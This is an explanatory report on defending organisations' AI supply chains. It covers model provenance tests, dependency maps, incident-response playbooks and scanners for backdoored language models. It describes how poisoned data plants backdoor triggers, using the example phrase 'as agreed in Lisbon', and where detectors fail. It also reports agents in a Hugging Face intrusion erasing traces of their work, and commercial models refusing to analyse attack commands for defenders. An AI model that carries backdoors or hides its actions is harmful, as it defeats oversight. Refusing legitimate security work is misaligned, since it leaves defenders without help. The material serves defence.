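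The weight measures had the opposite weakness, giving low scores to some models that were related. After Llemma's long retraining, its ICS similarity to Llama 2 was only 0.02, although Zhu and colleagues' test easily detected the relationship. Removing parts of a model to make it smaller reduced PCS to almost zero. TrFP still worked after both kinds of change, and after an attacker who knew the method but not the 200 test inputs tried to disguise two models. Its perfect score comes from a comparison of seven model families by its own developers, and it needs access to the model's internal activity, which hosted services rarely give.

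*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool for routine checks that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights instead of the whole file, which might be 15 gigabytes. A scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research showing that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent.

The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. These samples are small enough that, at a 95% confidence level, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3% and the tool could miss about a fifth of parents. It also returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers had made by expanding another model from 32 layers to 48. A negative result therefore does not prove that a model has no parent in the tool's database.

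Merged models have several parents. In one case, modelDNA estimated the shares of three parents to within about one percentage point of the published recipe. But the user has to supply the candidate parents, and leaving out a true parent makes the estimated shares misleading. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely parents instead of a single one, with a chosen level of confidence that the set includes every true parent.

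### Comparing answers

Customers who rent a model can't inspect its weights, but they can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same random prompts and count how often the next tokens match. The test excludes prompts with an obvious continuation, such as the start of a famous quotation, because almost any model would complete those the same way.

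Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test needs a baseline. Nikolić and colleagues compare the model with several control models that are not its ancestors. They identify the suspect as the parent only if it agrees with the model significantly more often than every control does, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

In experiments on more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of true relationships using 3,000 prompts, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. With more prompts, it found more true parents but also reported more models that were merely similar. The researchers got comparable results with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the candidate parents and controls disagreed most.

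These figures are for picking each model's parent from many candidates. When the researchers instead named one suspected parent for each model, almost every relationship the test reported was real. This second setup is closer to the situation of an organisation that has just learned of a problem in one base model and wants to know which of its other models derive from it. Nikolić and colleagues give that situation as a reason for the test.

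The test's results depend heavily on which controls are used. When it used only four, picked at random from a varied collection that included medical and programming models, fewer than 10% of the relationships it reported were real. A medical model will agree with another medical model more than with a general one, so the controls should include models for the same kind of work. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a true parent, and so can a developer who deliberately alters the answers. None of the models tested had more than 4 billion weights, so the test's accuracy on large commercial models is uncertain.

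Comparing models' answers without controls can be badly misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of Llama 2, the model it derives from, than two separately trained models' predictions differed from each other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also says that tests based on similar outputs are not always reliable. If the weights are available, staff should compare those first.

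### Identifying the model that wrote the training data

None of the weight tests can show that a model learned from another model's answers, because the student does not inherit the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues' test classifies such a pair as independent if the two models started from different random weights. A compromised teacher can still pass on unwanted behaviour, so investigators need a different test for these cases.

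Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how predictable each answer is to both versions. The score for an answer is:

score = *ℓ*(earlier version) − *ℓ*(student)

Here *ℓ* is the average surprise per token, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability. If the student learned from a certain teacher, training should have lowered the student's *ℓ* on that teacher's answers, so the teacher with the highest average score is the most likely source.

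The researchers trained 24 students themselves and kept the 19 that had improved. The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the earlier version, using only the student's own surprise, the researchers identified one of the three teachers in 29% of cases and never identified the other two.

The method needs the probabilities that the student assigns to each token, an earlier version of the student that did not learn from the same teacher, and a list of candidate teachers that includes the right one. An organisation will usually have all of these for its own models but not for purchased ones. Rawat and colleagues tested only students that had a single teacher in the last stage of training, so the method may fail when several models generated the training data. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) presents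 another method that also requires no preparation by the teacher's owner.

Organisations can make this dependency easier to detect by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, to text that their models write. In the *TextSeal* (2026) experiments, student models trained on watermarked answers picked up enough of the pattern for a test to detect it. Rawat and colleagues point out that later training can often weaken or remove such marks, so a watermark cannot replace a written record.

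### Choosing a method

Many dependencies leave no trace that any of these tests can find. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different random weights, and their test correctly treated the models as independent. If that dataset had been poisoned, both models would have been exposed, but comparing their weights would not have revealed the shared exposure. Comparing weights also would not reveal a model that only filtered data or scored answers during another model's development. Adhikesaven and colleagues verified 1,654 links, of which 28 were between models' weights, the kind that weight tests are designed to find.

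| Missing information | Method | Access needed | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of a downloaded model | Compare weights | Both models' weights | Missing a parent after changes to the model's layers |
| Parent of a hosted model | Compare answers, with controls | Permission to send hundreds or thousands of prompts | Mistaking similar training for common ancestry |
| Model that wrote the training data | Compare the student with its earlier version | Token probabilities, an earlier version and a list of candidates | Overlooking a teacher that is not on the list |
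| Dataset, filter or test set | Read documents, code and logs | The developer's records | Missing or false statements |

Reading the documents usually comes first, because it can uncover every kind of dependency and suggests candidates for the tests. Staff can then test the most important links, such as the parent of a model used in many systems. A test result that contradicts the documents is worth investigating, because the supplier may have described the model wrongly or someone may have replaced the file.

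### Marking uncertain links in the map

Links found in these ways belong on the map, but responders need to be able to distinguish them from links that the training software recorded. Two extra columns are enough: one for the status of the link and one for the evidence. Suppose the insurer has bought a call summariser whose manual says only that it uses "Olmo 3 32B", and has discovered that nobody recorded the base model of its complaints sorter. Its map might then contain these rows:

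| item | use | component | status | evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letters-may | generated by | drafting-model-3 | recorded | Log of the program that wrote the letters |
| call summariser | runs | Olmo 3 32B, version unknown | declared | Supplier's manual |
| Olmo 3 32B, version unknown | may be | Olmo-3-32B-Think | possible | Supplier has not named the version |
| complaints-model-1 | related to | base-model-B | tested | Comparison of weights, p-value below 0.000001 |

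The rows for the call summariser adapt an idea from ModSleuth, which attaches each link to the most specific name that the evidence supports. If staff recorded a guessed version, they would miss the product when an alert concerned a different one. With a "may be" row for each possible version, a search for any of them finds the call summariser and shows that the connection is uncertain.

The complaints sorter is listed as "related to" the other model because comparing weights cannot show which model came first. One may derive from the other, or both may derive from a third. Dates often settle the direction. Until they do, staff should enter the link both ways so that a search for either model finds the other. This link matters because the drafting tool that wrote the complaints sorter's training data also uses base-model-B, so hidden traits could have passed to the sorter through the letters.

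Responders can then run the search for exposed systems twice, once with all links and once with only the recorded ones. For the second search, they add `AND status = 'recorded'` to the line that names the component and to the line that joins the tables. Any system that appears only in the first search depends on at least one uncertain link, and responders can check that link before they shut the system down. If the system could do serious harm during the check, they may have to restrict it first.

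The evidence column should give the score, the method, the date and the models compared. A similarity of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of common ancestry; in Tang and colleagues' comparison, unrelated pairs averaged 0.73 under REEF and 0.03 under PCS. Bin Adil and Aamir present their scores as probabilities but advise readers to rely on the ranking and verdict rather than the exact number. Their tool reports a parent only at 0.90 or above and labels results between 0.50 and 0.90 as suggestive. The map could show these suggestive results as "possible".

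Staff should record negative results too, so that nobody repeats a test during an emergency. But they should not delete a link that the training software recorded just because a test was negative, since the tests sometimes miss real parents. They should keep both entries until they have compared the model file's hash with the one in the training log.

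## Writing and rehearsing the response plan

A search of the dependency map can list the exposed systems in minutes. Somebody then has to decide which of them to switch off and how staff will do the work without them. A response plan records these decisions before an attack, when there is still time to debate them.

Organisations can draw on four main documents. The NIST publication by Nelson and colleagues covers security incidents of every kind. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds guidance specific to AI. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, is for security staff who may know little about generative AI. The fourth is a January 2025 playbook from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which the US Cybersecurity and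 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works with companies and other governments. It covers how organisations share information about attacks on AI and gives little guidance on how each should run its own response.

### Which attacks to plan for

Nelson and colleagues consider it impossible to write detailed procedures for every situation and recommend starting with the most common ones. For AI systems, a practical way to divide the playbooks is by how a compromise spreads. An organisation that trains models needs playbooks for malicious model files, backdoored models, poisoned training data, planted documents and stolen components. An organisation that only rents models can drop some of these, but it needs a playbook for an attack on its provider, which OWASP covers in a separate chapter.

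CoSAI also includes failures that involve no attacker, such as an AI agent that closes a curtain when somebody says thanks. Such cases can distract a security team, but the plan can't ignore them. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. It is a set of slides from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The sample includes only incidents reported by the media, so the figure doesn't show that attacks are rare. It does suggest that responders will often start with a fault of unknown cause. The plan should name who examines such faults and set a deadline after which the security team takes over if nobody has found an innocent explanation.

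### Who may take a model offline, and on what evidence

CoSAI's sample role matrix lists who does each task, who is accountable for it, whom they consult and whom they inform. In it, a machine-learning engineer takes a model offline and the incident commander is accountable. They consult the legal and compliance staff and inform the communications team. OWASP has a "model governance lead" decide whether to take a model offline and whether to return to an earlier version. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may reserve for themselves the decision to take critical services offline.

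Any of these arrangements can work if the plan names a person and a deputy for each title. It should also state whether responders may act at night if the lawyer doesn't answer the phone.

A shared component makes it harder to settle who is in charge, because the exposed systems may belong to several departments. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists at least four owners for even a single system: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. If each department decides whether to shut down its own system, one may leave a risky system running because it doesn't want to lose the use of it. One person should therefore have authority over all the exposed systems until the incident ends.

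The evidence needed to switch a system off depends on what it could do. Let *p* be the chance that an exposed system is affected, *H* the harm an affected system would do each day, and *C* the daily cost of managing without it. On average, switching it off is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

Suppose a backdoor in the insurer's fraud screen could let through $200,000 of false claims a day, and checking claims by hand would cost an extra $10,000 a day. The threshold is then 5%, so a credible alert and a match on the map may be enough. Staff review the drafting tool's letters, so it might do only $5,000 of harm a day. If replacing it would cost $4,000 a day, its threshold is 80%, and the insurer can wait for test results.

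These figures are guesses, but estimating them in advance shows which systems the insurer should restrict on suspicion alone. Systems that could injure somebody belong in that group without any calculation.

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend preparing graduated measures for each system. For example, a team that can cut an AI agent's access to one database within minutes may not have to shut down the whole application.

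### How to grade severity

Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the asset, the effect on its function and data, and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than handling them in the order they arrive. In OWASP's scoring method, responders rate an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on each of five scales: the AI's performance, the integrity and secrecy of data, availability, reputation and money, and the effort of repair. The incident's overall severity is its highest score rather than the average, so a critical effect on any one scale makes the whole incident critical.

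This method takes little account of how many systems share the problem. An altered dataset that could do moderate harm in one system scores 2, and may still score 2 if it could do the same harm in 20 systems. The scale for repair effort might raise the score, but only if responders remember to count every exposed system.

One solution is to score each exposed system as though it were affected, take the highest score, and add a level if the team can't examine all the exposed systems in a day. If the insurer's drafting tool and complaints sorter both score 2, and its team can examine only one system a day, the incident starts at 3. It drops back to 2 once staff have cleared either system. The extra level should apply only to credible alerts, because otherwise any rumour about a popular base model would trigger a major response.

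The severity level determines how quickly people must act. For a critical incident, OWASP gives example limits of 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. The 15-minute limit is realistic if the map is up to date and somebody with authority is on call. Four hours seems far too short for a poisoned dataset, because the team may have to retrain and test several models. Brennen warns that it can take weeks just to understand why an AI system went wrong. An organisation should set separate limits for each kind of attack and base them on times from its own drills.

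### What to log and how long to keep it

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so investigators may not be able to reproduce what an AI system did by running the prompt again. They have to rely on what the system recorded at the time. CoSAI recommends logging each prompt and answer, the model version, the documents the system retrieved, the tools it used, the time, and the identity of the user or program. A shared session number lets investigators connect entries from different parts of the system.

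These logs cover the running system. To trace a compromised component, responders also need records of who changed each dataset, which computers opened each model file and what went into each training run. OWASP suggests adding the model's identifier, the dataset's hash and the training run's number to ordinary security logs, which would let responders go straight from a suspicious event to the map. CoSAI says developers should also track which users' inputs enter later training data.

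Conversations contain personal information, so the organisation can't keep everything forever. Meghnagi and colleagues advise treating the logs as sensitive data by restricting access, limiting how long they are kept and, where feasible, masking personal details. CoSAI recommends setting the retention period while designing the system.

Different kinds of logs need different time limits. The insurer could clear its fraud screen in June only because it still had the record of a copy made in January. A 90-day limit would have deleted that record. Records of training runs and copied components contain little personal information and take up little space, so the organisation can keep them for as long as any model that depends on them is in service. It can delete logs of conversations much sooner. Both kinds should go to storage where an intruder who controls the AI system can't change them, since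 the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to remove traces of their work.

### Which clean versions to keep, and where

Nelson and colleagues rate backups as a high priority for incident response. For an AI system, a useful backup includes the base model, adapters, training data, prompts, document collections and the software needed to run them. A saved model may be useless without the exact package version that loads it.

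The organisation should keep several versions of each component, because the most recent backup may already be poisoned. A "clean" version can only mean one that predates the earliest suspected change. The organisation should store the copies separately, under accounts that the people and programs running daily training can't use. It can't copy a hosted model, so the plan should record how long the provider will keep older versions available.

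CoSAI recommends testing restoration regularly. The tests should include running the restored model in the current application, since an intact file may no longer work with the rest of the system.

### What replaces each system

Brennen argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. The plan states what to do with the system during the weeks it may take to find the cause of a problem. An older model, a simple set of rules, or people may replace the system during that time.

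Staff should look up each replacement on the dependency map. If the insurer planned to use its claims assistant to draft letters when the drafting tool was off, a compromise of the base model they share would disable both. Two replacements can also depend on the same people. It might take six claims handlers to replace the fraud screen and five to replace the complaints sorter. A department with ten handlers could cover either system but not both, and a poisoned claims archive could require replacing both at once.

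Nelson and colleagues recommend aligning the response plan with the business continuity plan, which covers how the organisation keeps working during any disruption. The people who maintain that plan can find conflicts like this one if they know which systems are likely to fail together.

### Whom to call at suppliers

The plan should list each supplier's components and security contacts, including a contact for nights and weekends. It should also list the questions to ask the supplier: which versions the attack changed, when the change began, what the hashes of those versions are, and which other products contain them. Public models often come with no contract, and the author may be one person who never answers, so the plan should list the security team of the hub that hosts the model.

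CoSAI assigns model providers responsibility for the base model, its safety training and the computers it runs on. Organisations that use the model are responsible for their prompts, filters and compliance, and for detecting incidents in their own applications. This division doesn't cover who must warn whom when a dataset behind the model turns out to be poisoned. CoSAI separately advises organisations to set time limits for disclosing supply-chain compromises, and contracts should include these limits.

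Nelson and colleagues rate knowing suppliers and ranking them by importance as a low priority. A low rating means that, for most organisations, the activity supports incident response only indirectly. They invite organisations to adjust the ratings, and an organisation whose AI systems mostly run on other people's models has good reason to raise this one.

Responders also need a way to reach one another if the attacker can read the company's email. OWASP suggests a second channel outside the organisation's systems, such as Signal.

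### How the four documents compare

| Question | Nelson and colleagues | CoSAI | OWASP | JCDC playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Security incidents of all kinds | Attacks on AI systems, and some failures | Incidents involving generative AI | Sharing information about attacks on AI |
| Who may shut a system down | Each organisation assigns the authority | Incident commander | Model governance lead | Outside its subject |
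| Severity | A list of factors to weigh | Severity, extent and regulatory exposure | Highest of five scores | Outside its subject |
| Logs | General security logs | Detailed list for AI systems | Security logs with model and dataset identifiers | Information to pass to partners |
| Clean versions | Protected and tested backups | Backups of models and search indexes | Signed reference copies | Outside its subject |
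| Suppliers | Contracts that require disclosure of incidents | Separate duties for providers and users | Contracts that require notice of breaches | Contact between companies and CISA |

Nelson and colleagues address shared components by asking organisations to know how their assets depend on one another and to check other potential targets for signs of an attack. They warn that a superficial search could let an incident continue elsewhere unnoticed. The signs they mean are mostly traces of an intruder, which a model trained on poisoned data would not show.

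OWASP gives the most direct guidance on tracing compromised datasets and models. It defines an incident's "blast radius" to include datasets, model versions and any other AI system that uses the compromised system's output, and recommends tracing these with an inventory and diagrams. For a malicious software package, it tells responders to find every version in use, check shared model files and identify the teams involved.

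CoSAI recommends keeping an inventory of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies, but its sample playbook for data poisoning doesn't use one. The playbook runs a program that looks for anomalies in one training file, asks a person to review the results, and then ends, whatever the person finds. It has no step for finding the models trained on that file. CoSAI wrote its sample playbooks in CACAO, a format that security software can run automatically. The sample for prompt injection uses a type of step that is missing from CoSAI's own list of CACAO steps, so teams should test the samples before relying on them.

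A company may learn through the JCDC playbook that a component is compromised, but it still needs its own map to find where it uses that component.

### NIST's work in 2026

In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and concluded that organisations want practical guidance that builds on their existing security work (NIST, 2026). *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (Washington Technology, 2026) reported that a NIST manager expected the profile that summer. NIST also planned to publish sets of security measures for different kinds of AI system alongside the profile.

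The second project concerns incident response itself. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop to find gaps in existing guidance and inform future guidelines. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed one line of work on attacks against AI and another on harm from AI misuse or malfunction.

Any changes to 800-61 were still undecided. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which real incidents would justify new guidance and pointed out that the current publication doesn't assume that defenders use AI. Two months later, the intrusion into Hugging Face provided an example in which both attackers and defenders used AI.

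### Whether an existing security plan is enough

The confirmed damage in the 2026 incidents came from malicious code, stolen keys and planted instructions. An ordinary cybersecurity plan already covers the first two. Responders isolate machines, replace keys, preserve evidence and restore backups. The plan also provides for on-call staff and lawyers who know the reporting rules.

Meghnagi and colleagues reply that such plans assume that a system behaves the same way each time, that a patch can fix it, and that the evidence is in the usual logs. When an attacker persuades a chatbot to reveal another customer's data, the network records an ordinary successful request. Meghnagi and colleagues are consultants at Deloitte Italy, which may profit from demand for such work, but an organisation can easily check whether its own plan makes these assumptions.

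The response plan should explain how to find every model trained on a given dataset and cover models that pass their tests but may have a backdoor. It should also name a replacement for each AI system, one that doesn't share components with the original. A plan written for stolen passwords and ransomware probably won't meet any of these requirements.

Adding to the existing plan is a better way to fill these gaps than writing a separate AI plan. With separate plans, two teams might each expect the other to take charge of an incident such as a malicious model file, which is both an AI problem and an ordinary intrusion. Both CoSAI and OWASP present their guidance as an addition to general incident response.

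### A playbook for a poisoned training dataset

The following example is for the insurer. Other organisations would need to change the roles and time limits. Staff start the playbook when any of these things happens:

- A supplier, model hub or researcher reports that somebody altered a dataset the insurer uses.
- A dataset's hash no longer matches the one on the map, and no approved change explains it.
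- Staff find training examples whose origin nobody can explain.
- A model reacts to a particular word or phrase in a way that its developers can't explain.

In the first hour, they take these steps:

1. The duty officer appoints an incident lead and opens a record of every action and decision.
2. The dataset's owner makes it read-only and stops all training that uses it, including scheduled runs. Nobody deletes or corrects anything yet.
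3. The owner copies the dataset, its earlier versions and its access logs to separate storage.
4. A responder searches the dependency map for the dataset by name and by hash. The search includes uncertain links and has no date limit, because nobody knows yet when the change began.
5. The lead calls the owner of each system on the list, grades the incident, and switches every system that the plan marks "restrict on suspicion" to its replacement.

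If the list isn't ready after 30 minutes, the lead restricts every system with that mark unless its owner can show that the system doesn't depend on the dataset. This prevents a fault in the map from delaying the whole response.

The lead then works through five questions. The answers may change as the investigation continues.

| Question | If yes | If no or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody change the dataset without approval? | Continue. | Close the incident as a false alarm only if staff can explain every difference from an older copy. |
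| Do the logs or older copies show when the change began? | Search the map again from that date, and set aside systems that used earlier copies. | Keep every system on the list. |
| Could the attacker have changed other components? | Start the intrusion playbook as well, and search the map for each of those components. | Treat "unknown" as "yes" until the logs rule it out. |
| Did an exposed model write or filter data for another model? | Add any missing links to the map and search again. | Treat "unknown" as "yes" for systems that could do serious harm. |
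| Do the training records show that a system never used the altered part? | Return the system to service. | Keep it restricted, or run it under close watch if the possible harm is low, until investigators have examined it. |

Neither a clean test result nor a small number of poisoned examples is enough to answer "yes" to the last question.

The lead may close the incident when all of these conditions hold:

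- Staff have closed the attacker's way in, or a senior manager has accepted in writing that they can't find it.
- A final search of the map finds no exposed system without a recorded outcome. Staff have cleared, repaired, replaced or retired each one, or a named manager has agreed to keep it running until a set review date.
- The insurer has approved a clean version of the dataset, and its training software rejects the hash of the altered one.
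- Staff have warned everyone outside the company who received the dataset or a model trained on it.

Without such conditions, an investigation tends to end when the first damaged system works again. In this case, that system would probably be the drafting tool, and the complaints sorter, which was trained on the tool's letters, might keep running.

### Discussion exercises

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, people talk through an imaginary attack and make the decisions they would face in a real one. Brennen describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. The scenario is good practice for deciding whether to trust a doubtful system, but it involves only one system and no attacker.

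CISA has run two tabletop exercises with companies, US agencies and international participants. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says they aimed to find ways for government and industry to share information and work together on AI security incidents. The lessons went into the JCDC playbook. An organisation could use the same format to practise with its main suppliers.

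Meghnagi and colleagues recommend a scenario in which planted instructions make an application leak documents. An organisation that wants to rehearse the compromise of a shared component will probably have to write its own scenario. The insurer's exercise might open with an email from a researcher who has found strange entries in the claims archive. After 20 minutes, the organiser reveals that the replacement for one system uses the same archive. Later, the head of claims refuses to switch off the fraud screen at the end of the quarter. Participants would learn whether the plan gives anybody the authority to overrule him.

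CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, with a different scenario each time. OWASP suggests the same frequency for companies with 200 to 2,000 employees and wants the business owners of the systems to take part.

### Technical drills and what to measure

In a technical drill, the team carries out the steps of the plan. This can reveal problems that a meeting would miss, such as nobody having the password needed to switch off a model. CoSAI recommends practising log analysis, containment and recovery, and timing the results. An organiser can extend the random-component test of the map by having the team also switch off every system it finds, using test copies where an interruption would be harmful. Some drills should take place at night, without the person who usually runs the map, or with the main network unavailable.

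| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Time to list exposed systems | Responders receive the component's name and version | They have a full list, and every owner has replied |
| Time to decide | The list is ready | The person in charge has decided what to do with each system |
| Time to switch to the replacement | The order goes out | The replacement is doing the work and the exposed system receives none |
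| Time to restore a clean version | Responders choose a version | It passes its tests in the current application |

The team should also count the exposed systems it missed. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest reporting to the board the average time taken to contain each kind of attack. When systems share components, the report should also include the slowest system, because the average can mislead. If three systems take 10, 15 and 240 minutes to switch off, the average is 88 minutes, but a possibly poisoned model was in use for four hours.

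### Whether rehearsal helps

Nelson and colleagues give exercises a high priority but claim only that they may provide useful information and prepare staff. Brennen and CISA describe their exercises without comparing teams that rehearsed with teams that didn't. So the case for rehearsal rests mostly on common sense and on faults that a drill could have revealed.

When Hugging Face responded to an attack in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands. A drill with realistic logs would probably have revealed this problem beforehand. This is some evidence that drills can find faults in a plan, but it doesn't show how much faster a rehearsed team would respond.

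An organisation can collect better evidence about itself by running unannounced drills over a year and comparing the times. Each drill should use a different component of similar difficulty. If the team always searches for the claims archive, its times may improve only because people remember which systems are on the list.

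## Tracing an alert to every affected system

CoSAI includes identifying the affected components in initial triage, along with confirming that an attack has occurred. When staff learn that a component is compromised, they search the dependency map downstream for every system that depends on it. If several systems misbehave for no known reason, they search upstream for components those systems share. These searches only identify systems and components that may be compromised, so staff then have to test them. Current tests miss too many backdoors for a clean result to rule one out.

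Suppose the insurer now runs 14 AI systems. Several were trained on service-chats, a public collection of customer-service conversations. Its maintainers announce that an intruder altered version 3, released on 4 May 2026, and that versions 4 and 5 contain the same alterations.

### Searching downstream from a component

A downstream search follows links in the same way as the earlier query for the claims archive, but it also filters them by version and type of use. This pseudocode runs the search twice, once along every link and once along only the links that could pass on the poison:

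```
function reach(start, follow):
    found = {start}
    queue = [start]
    while queue is not empty:
        current = take the first item from queue
        for each link in the map with link.component = current:
            if follow(link) and link.item is not in found:
                add link.item to found and to queue
    return every system in found

function can_carry_poison(link):
    if link.use = "evaluated with":
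        return false
    if link.component = "service-chats":
        if link.version is known:
            return link.version >= 3
        return link.copied_on is unknown or link.copied_on >= 2026-05-04
    return true

connected = reach("service-chats", all links)
exposed = reach("service-chats", can_carry_poison)
```

The version and date filters apply only to links that start at the dataset itself, because later links may not involve a dataset version. For example, a model may have been trained on letters that another model wrote, and those letters have no service-chats version. The list of items already found keeps the search from looping when a system's logs become its own training data.

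The unfiltered search returns nine systems. Two of them, an email router and a translation tool, were trained on versions 1 and 2. The developers of a third, a price-quoting tool, used version 4 only for evaluation. The filtered search excludes these three, leaving six exposed systems. The developers of the quoting tool should still repeat their evaluation with clean data.

Filtering the search by how each system used the dataset works for poisoned data. If the dataset's files had contained malicious code, opening them for an evaluation would have exposed a computer as much as any other use, and staff would have to remove the filter. They should also repeat the search if the maintainers later find that the intruder arrived before version 3.

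### Searching upstream from misbehaving systems

Now suppose there has been no announcement, but staff notice that the phone assistant, the fraud screen and the complaints sorter have each approved or ignored something they should have stopped. Staff follow the links in the opposite direction, from each of these systems to its components, and list every component they reach, with its version. They then count how many of the three systems, and how many of the others, depend on each component.

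| Component | Misbehaving systems (of 3) | Other systems (of 11) | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logging package | 3 | 11 | 100% |
| base-model-B | 2 | 4 | 38% |
| service-chats, version 3 or later | 3 | 3 | 5% |

The last column is calculated as if the three misbehaving systems had been picked at random from the 14. Six systems depend on the later versions of service-chats, so the probability that all three would be among them is 6/14 × 5/13 × 4/12, or about 5%. Every system uses the logging package, so the fact that these three use it is little reason to suspect it, although it could still be the cause.

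A low probability of a chance match doesn't prove that a component is the cause. If the map held 100 components with six users each, about five would match all three systems by chance. The misbehaving systems may also have separate causes, in which case they need not share any component. The other systems' good results are weak evidence, since those systems may not have encountered the trigger yet.

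Staff would have missed the service-chats dataset if they had listed only direct components, because the complaints sorter depends on it only through letters written by the drafting tool. Once staff identify a suspected source, they run the downstream search from it, which here adds three systems that haven't shown problems yet.

### Deciding which systems to examine first

An attacker can use a backdoor only by getting the trigger into the system's input, so the insurer ranks the six systems by access as well as by possible harm, which the plan scores from 1 to 4. A system scores 3 for access if anyone can send it text or speech, 2 if it receives outsiders' words through a claim, letter or recording, and 1 if it receives only what staff write.

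| Exposed system | Connection to service-chats | Harm | Access | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone assistant, which can change bank details | Trained on version 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Fraud screen | Trained on version 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Claims assistant | Trained on version 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Drafting tool | Trained on version 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Complaints sorter | Trained on the drafting tool's letters | 2 | 2 | 4 |
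| Call summariser | Supplier names the dataset but no version | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The products of the scores give only a rough order. The drafting tool goes ahead of the complaints sorter because a backdoor in the tool would make one in the sorter more likely. None of the six systems scores 1 for access. Only employees operate the drafting tool, but they paste customers' letters into it, so it doesn't score 1 either.

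### Checking files and training records

File checks come first because they are quick and can sometimes clear a system. Staff compare the hash of the data each training run loaded with the hashes of the published versions. If the call summariser's supplier can show that the training run used version 2, staff remove the summariser from the list. Staff should also check the model files with an ordinary malware scanner, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends as a first line of defence against malicious code.

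The insurer can also compare the poisoned dataset with an earlier, clean version, an advantage that most research on backdoors does not assume. Suppose 9,000 conversations changed between versions 2 and 3, and 600 of the new ones contain the phrase "as agreed in Lisbon", after which the employee grants whatever the customer wants. Staff can send each exposed system the same requests with and without the phrase. If the phrase changes the decisions, the system is affected. If it doesn't, that is better evidence that the system is unaffected than a failed search without a known phrase would be, but the attacker may have planted a second trigger that is harder to see.

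### Searching for an unknown trigger

Where the data doesn't reveal the trigger, staff can look for it in the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Microsoft describes how it works:

1. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally surround chat messages and records what it writes next. Backdoored models often repeat pieces of the data that planted the backdoor.
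2. It picks out phrases that stand out in this text.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable.
4. It ranks the phrases by these signs. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner need not recover the exact wording.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at a 95% confidence level. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

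The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It has more difficulty with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, because the code differs each time. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked for this memorisation with their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found that only 1 of 512 texts the model produced was related to the backdoor.

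Another method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen reply instead of the trigger. It tries each word or fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model then continues the same way whatever the prompt. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes BAIT's results in a detection programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. The results are given as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a backdoored model a higher score than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98 on 125 language models, while the methods its developers compared it with averaged 0.61.

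These results depend on strong backdoors. Four teams' detectors had perfect scores on TrojAI models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and at worst was close to guessing. The drop was small for an earlier set of question-answering models. Later fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it, so the systems furthest from the compromised component may be the hardest to test.

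Triggers that depend on meaning, such as any message suggesting that the year is 2028, are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover them when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

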